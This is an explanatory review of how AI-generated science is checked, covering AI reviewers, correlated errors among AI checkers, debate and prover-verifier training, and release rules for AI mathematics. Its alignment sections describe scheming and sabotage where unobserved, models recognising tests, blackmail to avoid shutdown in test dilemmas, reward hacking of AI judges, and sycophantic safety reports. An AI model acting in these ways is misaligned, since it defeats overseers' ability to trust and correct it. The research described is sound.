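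Meng and colleagues require evidence for a paper's references, numbers, methods and conclusions, but this audit doesn't check the conclusions. An automated reviewer recommended accepting only 6 of ScientistOne's 15 papers. It gave the five systems' papers average marks of 2.5 to 3.1 out of 4 for clarity but only 1.1 to 2.3 for soundness. A common complaint was that the papers didn't compare their methods with the best published ones. Even an accurate score is little evidence that a new method is good if it was compared only with weak alternatives.

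### Do agents use the evidence they collect?

An agent can report its experiments accurately and still draw a conclusion that the results contradict. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) studied this in more than 25,000 runs with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B. The runs covered eight areas, including simulating molecules and identifying the chemicals in a solution.

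To analyse the agents' reasoning, the researchers labelled each step in a run as, for example, a hypothesis, a test, a piece of evidence or a change of belief, and recorded which steps referred to which. In 68% of the runs they analysed this way, the agent obtained some evidence but did not use it. In 53%, it stated a hypothesis it never tested. It changed its mind in response to contrary evidence in only 26%.

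These figures need careful interpretation. According to Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?*, they come from 619 labelled runs, and a run counted towards the 68% if the agent ignored evidence even once. Careful scientists probably leave a few results unused too. The rate was highest, at 82%, in routine tasks such as running simulations, where the agents tended to do best. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models under test, assigned the labels. The labels describe what the agents wrote, which may differ from what determined their answers.

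A later study avoids most of these problems because the researchers knew the right answer and could calculate the result of every possible experiment. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, 2026) simulated organisms that each had 20 made-up genes and one hidden fault, such as a gene stuck at high activity. An agent could raise, lower or block genes and observe the effects. It then had to name the fault and propose a treatment.

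All seven models tested were better at treating the organisms than at explaining them. Claude Opus 4.6 restored all 20 medium-difficulty organisms to health but identified only 55% of the faults. Changing one gene can compensate for a fault in another, so a successful treatment is weak evidence that the agent's explanation is right.

The agents usually had the evidence they needed. When several faults could explain the symptoms and an experiment could tell them apart, the agents ran at least one such experiment in 91% of sessions, but named the right fault in only 30% of those. One agent suspected a gene called G008 and tested it in three ways, and each result pointed to the true fault. After 14 more experiments, the agent still blamed G008, though its treatment worked despite the wrong diagnosis.

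Gogleva and colleagues then gave the models records of earlier sessions to find out which part of the reasoning failed. When they supplied the two possible faults and what each predicted for every experiment, the models chose correctly 88% to 100% of the time. When the models had to work out the predictions themselves, accuracy fell to between 51% and 74%. The models could find and interpret the decisive result, but they often couldn't work out what each explanation predicted. A reviewer can therefore ask for a list of the rival explanations and what each predicts, then compare those predictions with the data.

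Newer models may get the right answer without using the data. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, tested agents on 18 questions about gene activity in individual cells. They made versions of each dataset that lacked the evidence for the correct answer or had been altered to support a different one. An agent that relies on the data should notice when the evidence is missing and change its answer when the evidence supports a different one.

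The Claude agents, which included Opus 5.5, answered 95% of the questions correctly with the original data and still got 83% right without any data. Only 41% of their answers were correct and also responded properly to both changes. In one case, Zhang and Li deleted the gene PECAM1 and asked which gene identifies a certain cell type. The agent noted that PECAM1 was missing from the data and answered PECAM1, which is correct.

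Most of the agents that kept their original answer never mentioned that the data conflicted with well-established biology, though such a conflict might also lead a scientist to distrust the data. When Zhang and Li replaced the gene names with codes on ten of the questions, so that the agents couldn't rely on what they already knew, the share of runs that followed the altered evidence rose from 58% to 93%. So the agents could analyse the data, but prior knowledge often seems to have overridden the analysis. This does little harm when the textbook is right, but it could be a serious problem in research, where a discovery may be the result that contradicts the textbook.

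One proposed remedy is the protocol in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026), which requires an agent to give each hypothesis a probability and link every change in that probability to a piece of evidence. In the paper's experiments, an agent that only made plans never explicitly revised a belief. The protocol gives reviewers a record to check, but it may not improve the conclusions much. Ríos-García and colleagues found that the software and instructions around a model accounted for only 1.5% of the explained variation in success, compared with 41.4% for the model's reasoning ability. The written probabilities may also be as unfaithful as any other part of a transcript.

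### What happens when people carry out AI-generated ideas

Experts often have to judge a research idea before anyone has tried it. In an earlier study, experts rated ideas from an AI system above ideas from human researchers. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested whether this advantage would last once the ideas were carried out. They randomly assigned 43 researchers to carry out either an AI-generated or a human idea about language models. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on each project and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed without knowing where the idea came from.

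| Average score out of 10 | Before the project | After the project |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness, 24 AI ideas | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Effectiveness, 19 human ideas | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Overall, 24 AI ideas | 5.4 | 3.4 |
| Overall, 19 human ideas | 4.6 | 4.0 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures that the reviewers used both times. The AI ideas also ended up with slightly lower scores, but with only 43 projects this difference could easily be due to chance. The ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an old model by late 2026, so the study is a poor guide to how good AI-generated ideas are now. It is better evidence that experts who read a proposal may overrate it. In most cases, Si and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the scores before and after the projects were carried out.

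### Why AI safety research is the hard case

Alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, is especially hard to check. Many of its claims concern systems that don't exist yet, and others concern situations too dangerous to set up, such as giving a powerful system a real chance to escape human control. AI companies want to automate this research anyway, because they worry that people alone won't keep up with AI progress.

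In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds of research by how people evaluate them. In "number-go-up" research, they check whether a clear measurement has improved. In normal science, which for Carlsmith includes mathematics, they use experiments, predictions and proofs. In conceptual research, including philosophy and much thinking about the future, they mostly have to think about the argument. Carlsmith believes humanity's record of reaching agreement and making clear progress is much weaker in conceptual research.

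Suppose a paper claims that a sufficiently capable AI system with harmful goals would behave well in every test, because it would want its developers to release it. Readers can check whether the conclusion follows from the premises, look for a counterexample, and check whether current models can tell a test from real use. Objections of this kind overturned three of Claude's claims in Koren's comparison of working methods. But even if the argument passes these checks, nobody can confirm the prediction about future systems until they exist.

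Carlsmith is fairly optimistic because a lot of alignment research is normal science. AI systems could do that part first, under human supervision, and use it to develop better ways of evaluating the conceptual part. People can also study how an AI behaves on problems whose answers they know to predict how reliable it will be on problems whose answers they don't know. This fails if the AI is scheming, which means secretly pursuing its own goals. It might do excellent work where it expects to be checked and sabotage the rest, or hold back its best ideas.

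*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a reply from the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that the plan could fail even without scheming, because even experimental safety research depends on judgements that people make badly. Researchers can't measure directly whether a future system would cause harm, so they measure something else, such as honesty in test conversations, and then have to judge what the result implies about the danger. If people are bad at this, training an AI researcher on their approval will teach it to make the mistakes they don't notice.

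The AI researcher may also share the flaw it is studying. A model that tends to tell people what they want to hear might investigate the same tendency in its successor and report what its developers hope to hear, that there is little to worry about. Asking several copies of the model wouldn't help much, since they all have the same tendency. Bowkis and colleagues also expect AI researchers to make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model it is studying that it is being tested.

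A particular concern is combining many pieces of evidence that depend on the same assumption. Suppose a new model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. A safe model passes every test, and an unsafe one has a 50% chance of passing each test. If the tests are independent, an unsafe model passes all ten only about 0.1% of the time, so after ten passes the probability that the model is unsafe is also about 0.1%. But suppose there is a 10% chance that an unsafe model recognises all the tests and behaves well in them. After ten passes, the probability that the model is unsafe is still about 9%, and a thousand more tests of the same kind would hardly change it. Even if all ten test reports were correct, a summary that treated them as independent would badly underestimate this probability.

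Other sciences have survived long periods of bad judgement because experiments eventually corrected them. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the aether, a substance that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed carried light waves. Michelson and Morley's experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led physicists to abandon it. Being wrong for decades did little harm in that case, but developers who wrongly conclude that a very powerful AI system is safe may learn of the mistake only after releasing it.

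### A better test score without better behaviour

Developers can make safety research easier to check by turning it into "number-go-up" research, where progress is measured by a score. In a 2026 trial, Anthropic had Claude autonomously train other models to do better on public tests for common alignment failures, such as deception. Anyone can check whether the scores improved, but higher scores don't prove that the models became safer. Anthropic calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging".

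In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop models from misbehaving in a set of fictional dilemmas. In one, a model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down, and it can blackmail him. In others, it can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of the tests.

Kutasov and colleagues first trained the model on about 10,000 generated examples in which an AI faced similar dilemmas and resisted the temptation, which lowered the rate to 15%. They then used examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons, and the rate fell to about 3%. With nearly three times as much of this training material, it fell to about 1%.

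Training on these dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate automated audit that covered a wider range of situations. Without that audit, the project would have seemed a clear success, because the drop from 22% to 1% is large and other researchers with the same models and data could presumably reproduce it. New dilemmas of the same kind would probably not have revealed the problem, just as more photographs from the same clinic would not have revealed that the cancer program was recognising rulers. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without doing much to reduce it.

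Kutasov and colleagues had more success with a training set that looked less relevant. In these conversations, a user facing an ethical dilemma asks the AI for advice, so the AI itself is never under threat or tempted to misbehave. This set was about 1/28 the size of the largest set of test-like dilemmas, but it lowered the misbehaviour rate on the original tests just as much. The resulting model also had the best overall result in the separate audit, which makes the claim of better behaviour more credible. However, the audit covers a limited range of situations, and the researchers say they can't rule out misbehaviour that none of their tests detect.

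The released models followed a similar pattern. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas similar to the tests, and it almost never resorted to blackmail when tested. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained with the newer methods.

The case partly supports both Carlsmith and Bowkis et al. An experiment showed that the first approach had failed, as Carlsmith would hope. But the researchers had to decide for themselves that the blackmail test stood for a broader problem and that they needed a second measure. An AI researcher told only to lower the score on the first test would have had no reason to look further.

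## Can other AI systems do the checking?

How far to trust an AI checker depends on what it returns. Suppose a paper claims that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n ≥ 0. The formula does give primes for n = 0 to 39. One AI reviewer might call the claim doubtful. Another might point out that at n = 40 the formula gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. Trust in the first reviewer's opinion should depend on its track record, but anyone can confirm the counterexample with simple arithmetic, even if the system that found it is usually wrong.

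A failing test is just as easy to confirm, because the author can run the program and see the wrong output. A kernel can check a formal proof. Someone still has to confirm that a counterexample, such as the one Codex found in Koren's comparison of working methods, meets all the conditions of the claim. A counterexample can disprove a claim, but failing to find one does not prove it. Searching for counterexamples also cannot expose a bad proof of a true theorem.

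You, Cao and Gurevych (2026), in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, argue that developers should build AI reviewers to produce evidence of this kind instead of imitating human reviews. A system trained to predict reviewers' scores learns whatever reviewers reward, including good presentation. In their model, a paper with true value T gets the score S = T + (1 − q)Δ. Here Δ is the error that reviewers make when they judge by appearances, and q is the share of the judgement that rests on real verification. The correlation between score and true value is then

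ρ = 1 / √(1 + (1 − q)² r)

where r is the variance of Δ divided by the variance of T. When claims arrive faster than a community can verify them, q equals the community's capacity divided by the work the claims require. Suppose r = 4 and the community can do 80% of the work. The correlation is about 0.93. If the number of papers doubles and capacity stays the same, q falls to 0.4 and the correlation to 0.64. A tool that copies reviewers' scores leaves q where it was, whereas one that reruns code, repeats experiments with other random seeds or looks for counterexamples can raise it.

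In the formula, every score is a blend of evidence and appearances. If reviewers instead verified 80% of the papers completely and judged the rest by appearances, (1 − q)² would become 1 − q, and the correlation would fall from 0.75 to 0.54. Verification helps in both versions, though by different amounts. Both assume that verification reveals the true value exactly, so an AI check that makes mistakes would help less.

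### Searching for counterexamples in mathematics papers

Tim Gehrunger, a mathematician at ETH Zurich, and colleagues have tried this on a large scale. They had OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol extract the main theorems from papers on arXiv, the website where mathematicians post preprints, and search for explicit counterexamples. Each counterexample then went through verification and a classification by severity. Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), in which Gehrunger describes the study, gives these results:

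| Finding | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample | 35.67% | 60.58% |
| Edge: the wording has a gap, but the intention is clear | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Minor: an error with a simple repair | 30.49% | 16.06% |
| Major: a central claim needs reworking | 5.95% | 1.46% |

Major errors appear in 39 of the earlier papers and 2 of the later ones. If the true rate had not changed, a split at least this favourable to the later papers would happen by chance about 2% of the time. The fall in the other categories makes chance a poor explanation. The share of papers with any counterexample fell from about 64% to 39%.

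Gehrunger thinks that some authors probably ran an AI check before posting and fixed what it found, as many colleagues say they now do. But more than a quarter of arXiv papers in those two months acknowledged using AI, and Gehrunger notes that errors may be harder for a model to find in an argument that AI helped to write. In that case, the later papers may be no better than the earlier ones. The figures fit both explanations, but experts could help to distinguish between them by checking a sample of the later papers without AI or by formalising the main theorems.

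The 5.95% is also not the error rate of mathematics, because the search can't detect a wrong proof of a true theorem and will miss false theorems whose counterexamples are hard to construct. These omissions make the figure too low, though any false alarm that survived verification would raise it. The "edge" category shows how much depends on reading a statement as its author meant it. A theorem about all natural numbers that fails only at zero may fall into this category, like the version of Fermat's Last Theorem that Buzzard used as a warning.

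### How many known errors do AI reviewers find?

To measure what an AI reviewer misses, researchers need papers whose errors they already know. The SPOT benchmark (2025) consists of 83 published papers with 91 errors that the authors acknowledged, many of them serious enough for a retraction. The best model in the original tests, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors, and only 6.1% of the problems it reported matched a known error. FLAWS, also from 2025, uses planted errors. According to *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), it has 713 paper-error pairs, in which the error invalidates one of the paper's claims and the reviewer has to locate the altered passage. A check of 58 of the planted errors found 57 valid.

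Newer systems do far better on part of SPOT. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) tested the tool, PAT, on 29 errors in equations and proofs from 26 of SPOT's papers. PAT divides a paper into segments and uses more computing time on the harder ones. Several agents examine the segments with the whole paper as context, and a final agent combines their reports and searches the web for signs that a cited theorem or paper doesn't exist. A single call to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of the 29 errors (55.2%), and PAT, using the same model, found 26 (89.7%). In one paper, the single call accepted a false claim about Banach spaces, while PAT constructed a counterexample that invalidated the main theorem.

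These scores aren't comparable with the 21.1%. The full benchmark includes many problems of other kinds, such as duplicated figures, and the original grading was stricter about how a reviewer described an error. The retraction notices are public, so a newer model may have been trained on some of them. Human reviewers in the BMJ trials found about a third of the planted major errors at best, but they were reviewing medical papers and had much less time.

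The PAT scores also don't show how many false alarms came with the real errors. In an example from Jayaram and colleagues, a model lists ten problems each time it reads a paper and has a 10% chance of including a critical one, so someone has to sift through about 100 reported problems to find one critical error. They offered PAT to authors at two computer science conferences and surveyed them. At STOC, a theory conference, 55.8% of the 124 respondents said the feedback was mostly or entirely factual, as did 64.8% of the 733 at ICML, a machine learning conference. PAT still sometimes declared a correct proof wrong. But 11.6% of respondents at STOC and 35.4% at ICML said it had found a gap in their theory that took more than an hour to fix, and over 90% at both said they would use it again. PAT reviewed more than 4,700 submissions, so fewer than one author in five may have answered the survey,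 and satisfied authors may have been more likely to respond.

Finding a wrong equation is a different skill from noticing that a conclusion doesn't follow from the results. Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, tested the second skill using 133 papers about AI and language processing. They made 391 altered versions with faulty logic, for instance by changing a claim to beat certain earlier systems into a claim to beat all existing ones. They made another 540 versions with harmless changes, such as British spelling. Twelve AI reviewing set-ups then reviewed the originals and the altered versions.

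When a paper's logic is faulty, a good reviewer should say more about soundness, make fewer positive comments and give a lower score. None of the twelve AI reviewers did any of these significantly more for the faulty versions than for the harmless ones. To check that the method could detect a difference, Dycke and Gurevych also tested artificial reviews that mentioned the planted flaw and lowered the score. These stood out clearly. The most recent models tested were of the GPT-4.1 generation, so the result is mostly outdated.

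Even old systems scored better on other measures. In *PRISM* (2026), Reviewer2, one of the same systems, raised 59% to 68% of critical flaws, more than human reviews did. This may be because a system can do well on such a test by listing weaknesses that many papers share, without reacting to a particular planted flaw.

In a newer test of current models, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (*Tampered ML*, 2026) took experiment designs from published machine learning papers and introduced one flaw into each, usually changing about 2% of the text. A model is given the original and the flawed design and has to choose the sounder one. It gets credit only if it chooses correctly in both orders of presentation, so random guessing would score 25%. Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9%. Human validators judged about 86% of the items valid, so a perfect judge that had to guess on the rest would score only about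 90%. The test also leaves out pairs that were easy for several models.

The models' explanations show why they sometimes chose the flawed design. They tended to favor designs that were specific, open about their procedure or conventional. One model preferred a design that leaked information about the right answers, because that design disclosed the leak while the original didn't specify its procedure. In another pair, the flawed design excluded failed runs from the win rate. The model called this a red flag when it read the original first, and a perfect solution when it read the original second. An author who asks for a single opinion would see only one of these verdicts.

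### What is a second AI opinion worth?

Asking another AI system seems an obvious remedy, but agreement between two systems means less if they make the same mistakes. Suppose again that 100 of 1,000 claims are true, and that two checkers accept all of the true ones. Checker A also accepts 10% of the false claims, and checker B accepts 5%. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the rate at which both accept the same false claim as

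ab + ρ √(a(1 − a) b(1 − b))

where a and b are the checkers' error rates on false claims and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With independent errors, ρ is 0 and the rate is 0.5%. It can't exceed 5%, which it reaches if A accepts every false claim that B accepts.

| The claim passes | False claims accepted, out of 900 | Share of accepted claims that are true |
|---|---|---|
| Checker A only | 90 | 53% |
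| Checker B only | 45 | 69% |
| Both, with independent errors | 4.5 on average | 96% |
| Both, with a correlation of 0.25 | 19 | 84% |
| Both, where A shares all of B's errors | 45 | 69% |

In the last row, A adds nothing to B's verdict. The correlation of 0.25 is the average that Gorbett and colleagues measured between the answers of 15 open-weight models on five sets of true and false statements. Up to 37% of the statements that two models both accepted were false.

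*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found a similar overlap among 71 models answering multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

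Some of this agreement may come from bad questions. If the official answer is wrong, good models will agree on the right one and appear to share a mistake. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) lists flawed questions as one possible reason models from two companies were confident in the same wrong answers, though its sample has only 46 questions.

Larger panels of AI judges help less than their size suggests. If every pair of judges has errors with correlation ρ, a panel of n judges is worth about n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.391 among nine AI judges, which makes them worth about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time,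 compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option in 87% of cases. A majority vote can also do worse than the best model simply because weaker models outnumber it.

Gorbett and colleagues found little benefit in the common precaution of choosing models from different families. They trained simple classifiers to read each model's judgement from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that rate rose slightly. The rate ranged from 0.5% to 29% across pairs, so a second checker's accuracy probably matters more than its family.

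Some errors that two models share can be detected without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues ask both models about pairs of statements of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both statements, they must have accepted the same falsehood. Suppose two models both accept the false statement in 10 of 100 pairs. In 6 of those pairs they also both accept the true statement, and in the other 4 they both reject it. The test detects the first 6 shared errors but misses the other 4. It therefore gives only a minimum number of shared errors, and models that contradict themselves less often may share many errors that it can't detect.

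A second system helps most when it does a different kind of work, such as running the code instead of rereading the paper. This matters even more when the system being checked is the stronger one. Kim and colleagues found that a model that grades others against its own answers overrates weaker models that share its mistakes. It also underrates stronger models, because it marks their correct answers wrong on questions it got wrong itself.

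### Debate

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to help a weak judge assess a stronger system. Two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. The hope is that a judge who could not have found a flaw alone can recognise it once an opponent has pointed it out.

Suppose one debater, Alice, presents the result of a calculation with a million steps, and the other, Bob, says it is wrong. Alice states what the calculation gives at the halfway point. Bob says whether the mistake lies before or after that point, and they divide the half he picks in the same way. After 20 rounds, only one step remains for the judge to check, because 2²⁰ is just over a million. Irving and colleagues used a recursive procedure of this kind to prove that a judge with limited computing power can correctly settle problems far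 too hard to solve alone. The proof assumes that both debaters play perfectly and have unlimited computing power.

A dishonest debater can exploit the limits on what an opponent can work out. Say Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime. She divides this into thousands of smaller claims, each that the number has no factor in a particular range. Bob can run a quick test showing that the number is not prime, so he knows that at least one of the smaller claims is false. But to say which one, he would have to find a factor, which could take longer than anyone can wait. If the rules require him to identify a false claim, he loses even though he is right. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it has also come up in experiments with human debaters.

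In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), Alice still divides her claim into smaller ones, but Bob now only has to estimate the probability that each is true. Alice must then pick an estimate and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. In the example, Bob could lower his estimate slightly for every range. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she can't show that any particular estimate is wrong, and Bob wins.

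The main theorem has two parts. An honest Alice can win if she can divide her claim into smaller ones that she can solve and that support it in a stable way, meaning that small changes in their probabilities don't have a large effect on the conclusion. An honest Bob wins on average against a dishonest Alice, without needing much more computing power than she has. The argument about factors is unstable, so the method would reject it even for a number that really was prime. This is the safer kind of error, but it could seriously restrict the method's use in mathematics, where a proof often fails if a single lemma is false. Alice would have to find a more robust argument for the same theorem.

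An earlier preprint defined stability using the wrong kind of probability, which made the main theorem wrong. Three of the paper's authors found and repaired the error.

Experiments with debate have given mixed results. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate claims about little-known scientific and technical developments, such as mirror life. They arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the topic. Human judges chose the correct statement out of two 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% afterwards, which is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy did not improve when a single AI argued for one of the statements, an arrangement called consultancy. Combining several people's votes after debate, weighted by confidence,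 raised accuracy to 65.3%.

AI judges improved less consistently. In the version without planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that fall could be due to chance.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) may explain part of the variation. In its version of debate, a model proposes a solution to a programming or logic problem and a critic agrees or disagrees with it. This helped the judge in three of five pairings of models, reducing its rate of accepting wrong solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's points instead of merely summarising them. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking of its own once a critic had responded.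 A single independent critique gave nearly all of the benefit, and later rounds of argument made no measurable difference. The useful critiques often contained something the judge could test, such as an input on which the program failed. The explanation is tentative because it rests on only five pairings.

Debate can also help during training. A model trained to satisfy an AI judge may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, a problem called reward hacking. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a Gemini model trained to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. Without a critic, the share of correct answers peaked at 72.6% and then declined, while the judge's approval kept rising. With a critic trained to argue against each solution, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the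 official answers instead of the judge's opinion gave 77.3%.

The improvement in peak accuracy is small. The more important result is that accuracy didn't decline afterwards, because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training. But the critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues had to cap its critiques at 150 words, which also limits how well it can explain a real error.

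### Training a model to write checkable solutions

In a prover-verifier game, a model learns to write arguments that a weaker one can check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a large language model, the prover, to play two roles on school mathematics problems. They rewarded it for convincing a smaller model, the verifier, with correct solutions in its helpful role and incorrect solutions in its sneaky role. The verifier learned to distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the training alternated between the two models for several rounds.

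The goal is a verifier that accepts the helpful prover's correct solutions (completeness) and rejects every incorrect one (soundness). Kirchner and colleagues proved that the verifier has both properties in the game's ideal outcome, in which the verifier commits to a strategy, the prover gives its best response, and neither can do better by changing. But the proof also assumes that the prover can follow any strategy, and real training is not guaranteed to reach this outcome.

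Encouragingly, people with limited time got better at judging the helpful solutions as training went on, even though the training used only an AI verifier. But they got worse at judging the sneaky ones, so the same process also produces a model that is good at deceiving people.

The clearer solutions were less often correct, a loss that researchers call the legibility tax. The helpful prover solved about 60% of the test problems, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoid this by leaving the solving to one model and training another to rewrite its solutions in a form that a verifier can check. Their system got 56.9% of the problems right, almost the same as the solver alone, while their version of the older method got 22.3%. They used small, old models and didn't test whether people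 found the rewritten solutions easier to check. The rewritten solution only has to match the solver's final answer, so it may not show how the solver reached that answer.

Both kinds of prover-verifier training need problems with known answers, because the reward depends on whether a solution is correct. Kenton and colleagues used known answers only to measure their results, so debate training could in principle extend to research questions that nobody has solved. Experiments so far have tested it on problems with a short final answer, where a judge doesn't have to check every step of a long proof.

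## Who should check, and under what rules?

Expert time limits how many AI-generated claims can be checked, and Kallel and El Louadi describe the shortage with two rates. If a company has a budget B for a field and each formally proved claim costs g, claims arrive at a rate of B/g. If the field's experts can spare H hours a year and each audit takes a hours, they can audit H/a claims a year. An audit here means comparing the formal statement, including its definitions, with the question it is supposed to answer.

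OpenAI reported a computing cost of less than $2,000 per problem for its August results. Suppose a company spends $1 million a year on one field at $2,000 per claim, which produces 500 claims. Suppose also that 20 people know the field and read Lean fluently, that each can work 50 hours a year on audits, and that an audit takes 20 hours. Together they can audit 50 claims, or 10%. If the cost per claim then halves, the same budget produces 1,000 claims, but the experts can still audit only 50, or 5%. Readers could then infer very little from the label "formally verified" about whether an expert had read the statement.

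Kallel and El Louadi treat H and a as roughly fixed for the next few years, which is probably too pessimistic about a. If the formal statements used library definitions that experts had already reviewed, an audit might take 5 hours instead of 20, and the same people could do 200 a year. Many of the remaining claims may never need an audit, because nobody will build on them. But the shortage is real, and it extends beyond formal proofs. According to Scientific American, journal editors already receive more AI proofs than they can vet.

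### What should a company publish with its results?

Checkers lose a lot of time reconstructing what the producer already knows or could easily find out. In September 2026 a group of mathematicians tried to set rules about this. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* had announced on 21 September that an internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems, but mathematicians couldn't yet see most of the solutions.

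The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton hosts the group, known as AGMAI. Its nine members include Timothy Gowers, Edward Witten and Melanie Matchett Wood. OpenAI had approached some of them about an advisory board, but they set up an independent group instead. They take no payment and have no power over any company's decisions. Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, adds that the members signed nothing that limits what they can say in public, apart from ordinary confidentiality.

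AGMAI asked mathematicians what a responsible release would look like and received over 600 replies. In *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics*, published on 29 September 2026, AGMAI first asks AI companies to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on private models, then sets out what they should do if they continue. It recommends that a mathematician who fully understands a paper should post it, submit it to a journal and give talks about it, as usual. Most of the recommendations concern results that nobody understands yet. OpenAI published its 722 manuscripts a week later and said it had drawn on this advice.

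| What AGMAI asked for | What OpenAI did in October |
|---|---|
| No testing of advanced problems on private models | Continued, and defended the practice |
| Release as soon as possible | Published about two weeks after announcing the first 100 results |
| Thorough citations and readable papers | Promised to improve both in future releases |
| A scholarly repository that no AI company controls, with permanent identifiers and a record of changes | Used its own GitHub repository, with citation details and every earlier version |
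| For each result, the model's name, the prompts, a summary of the reasoning, the time and the cost | Announced ten reasoning summaries and estimates of the computing used, but did not name the model or mention prompts |
| Formal proofs as far as possible, and a clear status for each result | Supplied formal proofs for about 42% of the main results |
| The number of similar problems tried without success, and how the company chose them | Disclosed that it had tried about 4,000 problems |
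| Money for human understanding, which independent nonprofits would distribute | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes |

OpenAI therefore followed much of the advice, but followed it least closely where it would have given outsiders some control. Ten reasoning summaries can cover at most ten of the 372 families. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, notes that every earlier version stays public. This was useful the next day, when OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and Retraction Watch could link to the company's public change log.

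The most debatable recommendation is to publish results before anyone has understood or checked them. 王 (2026), in *OpenAI一次性发布700篇数学论文*, reports that Kevin Buzzard supports this because people waste effort working on a theorem that already has a proof. The argument is good for results with formal proofs but weaker for the rest, since a mathematician might abandon a sound project because of an announced proof that turns out to be wrong. A clear label on each result would reduce that risk, and AGMAI asked for one.

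AGMAI has left mathematicians to judge how far OpenAI followed its advice. AHM (2026), a statement from the Association for Human Mathematics, accuses OpenAI of ignoring AGMAI's central premise, the request not to test such problems on internal models at all. The accusation is accurate about that first request, but AGMAI wrote the rest of its document because its members expected companies to keep testing.

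Kallel and El Louadi would also require companies to disclose their total spending, including on failed attempts, as well as who reviewed the formal statements and what qualifications those reviewers had. They want this review to become a named job, with credit and if possible pay, and journals to record who did it. AGMAI asks for each formal proof to come with a standard metadata file, which already has a place for this information. In August, OpenAI's entry was "agent-reviewed".

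### Public registries and ProofForum

One audit can serve several proofs if they all prove the same formal statement. By late August, Kallel and El Louadi had counted at least three independent AI-generated counterexamples to Connes's rigidity conjecture. If each comes with its own definitions, an expert has to do three audits, which would take 60 hours at the rate in the example. If all three use a statement of the conjecture that an expert has already vetted, that one 20-hour audit is enough.

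Public registries of formal statements make this possible. Formal Conjectures, which Google DeepMind started in 2025, is an open collection of unsolved problems stated in Lean, and anyone can suggest corrections. Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis served the same purpose for that proof, which is a large part of why the certification took only a day. Experts get more done in the same hours this way, and they do the work earlier, when nobody has a result to defend. But they will spend many of those hours on problems that nobody solves.

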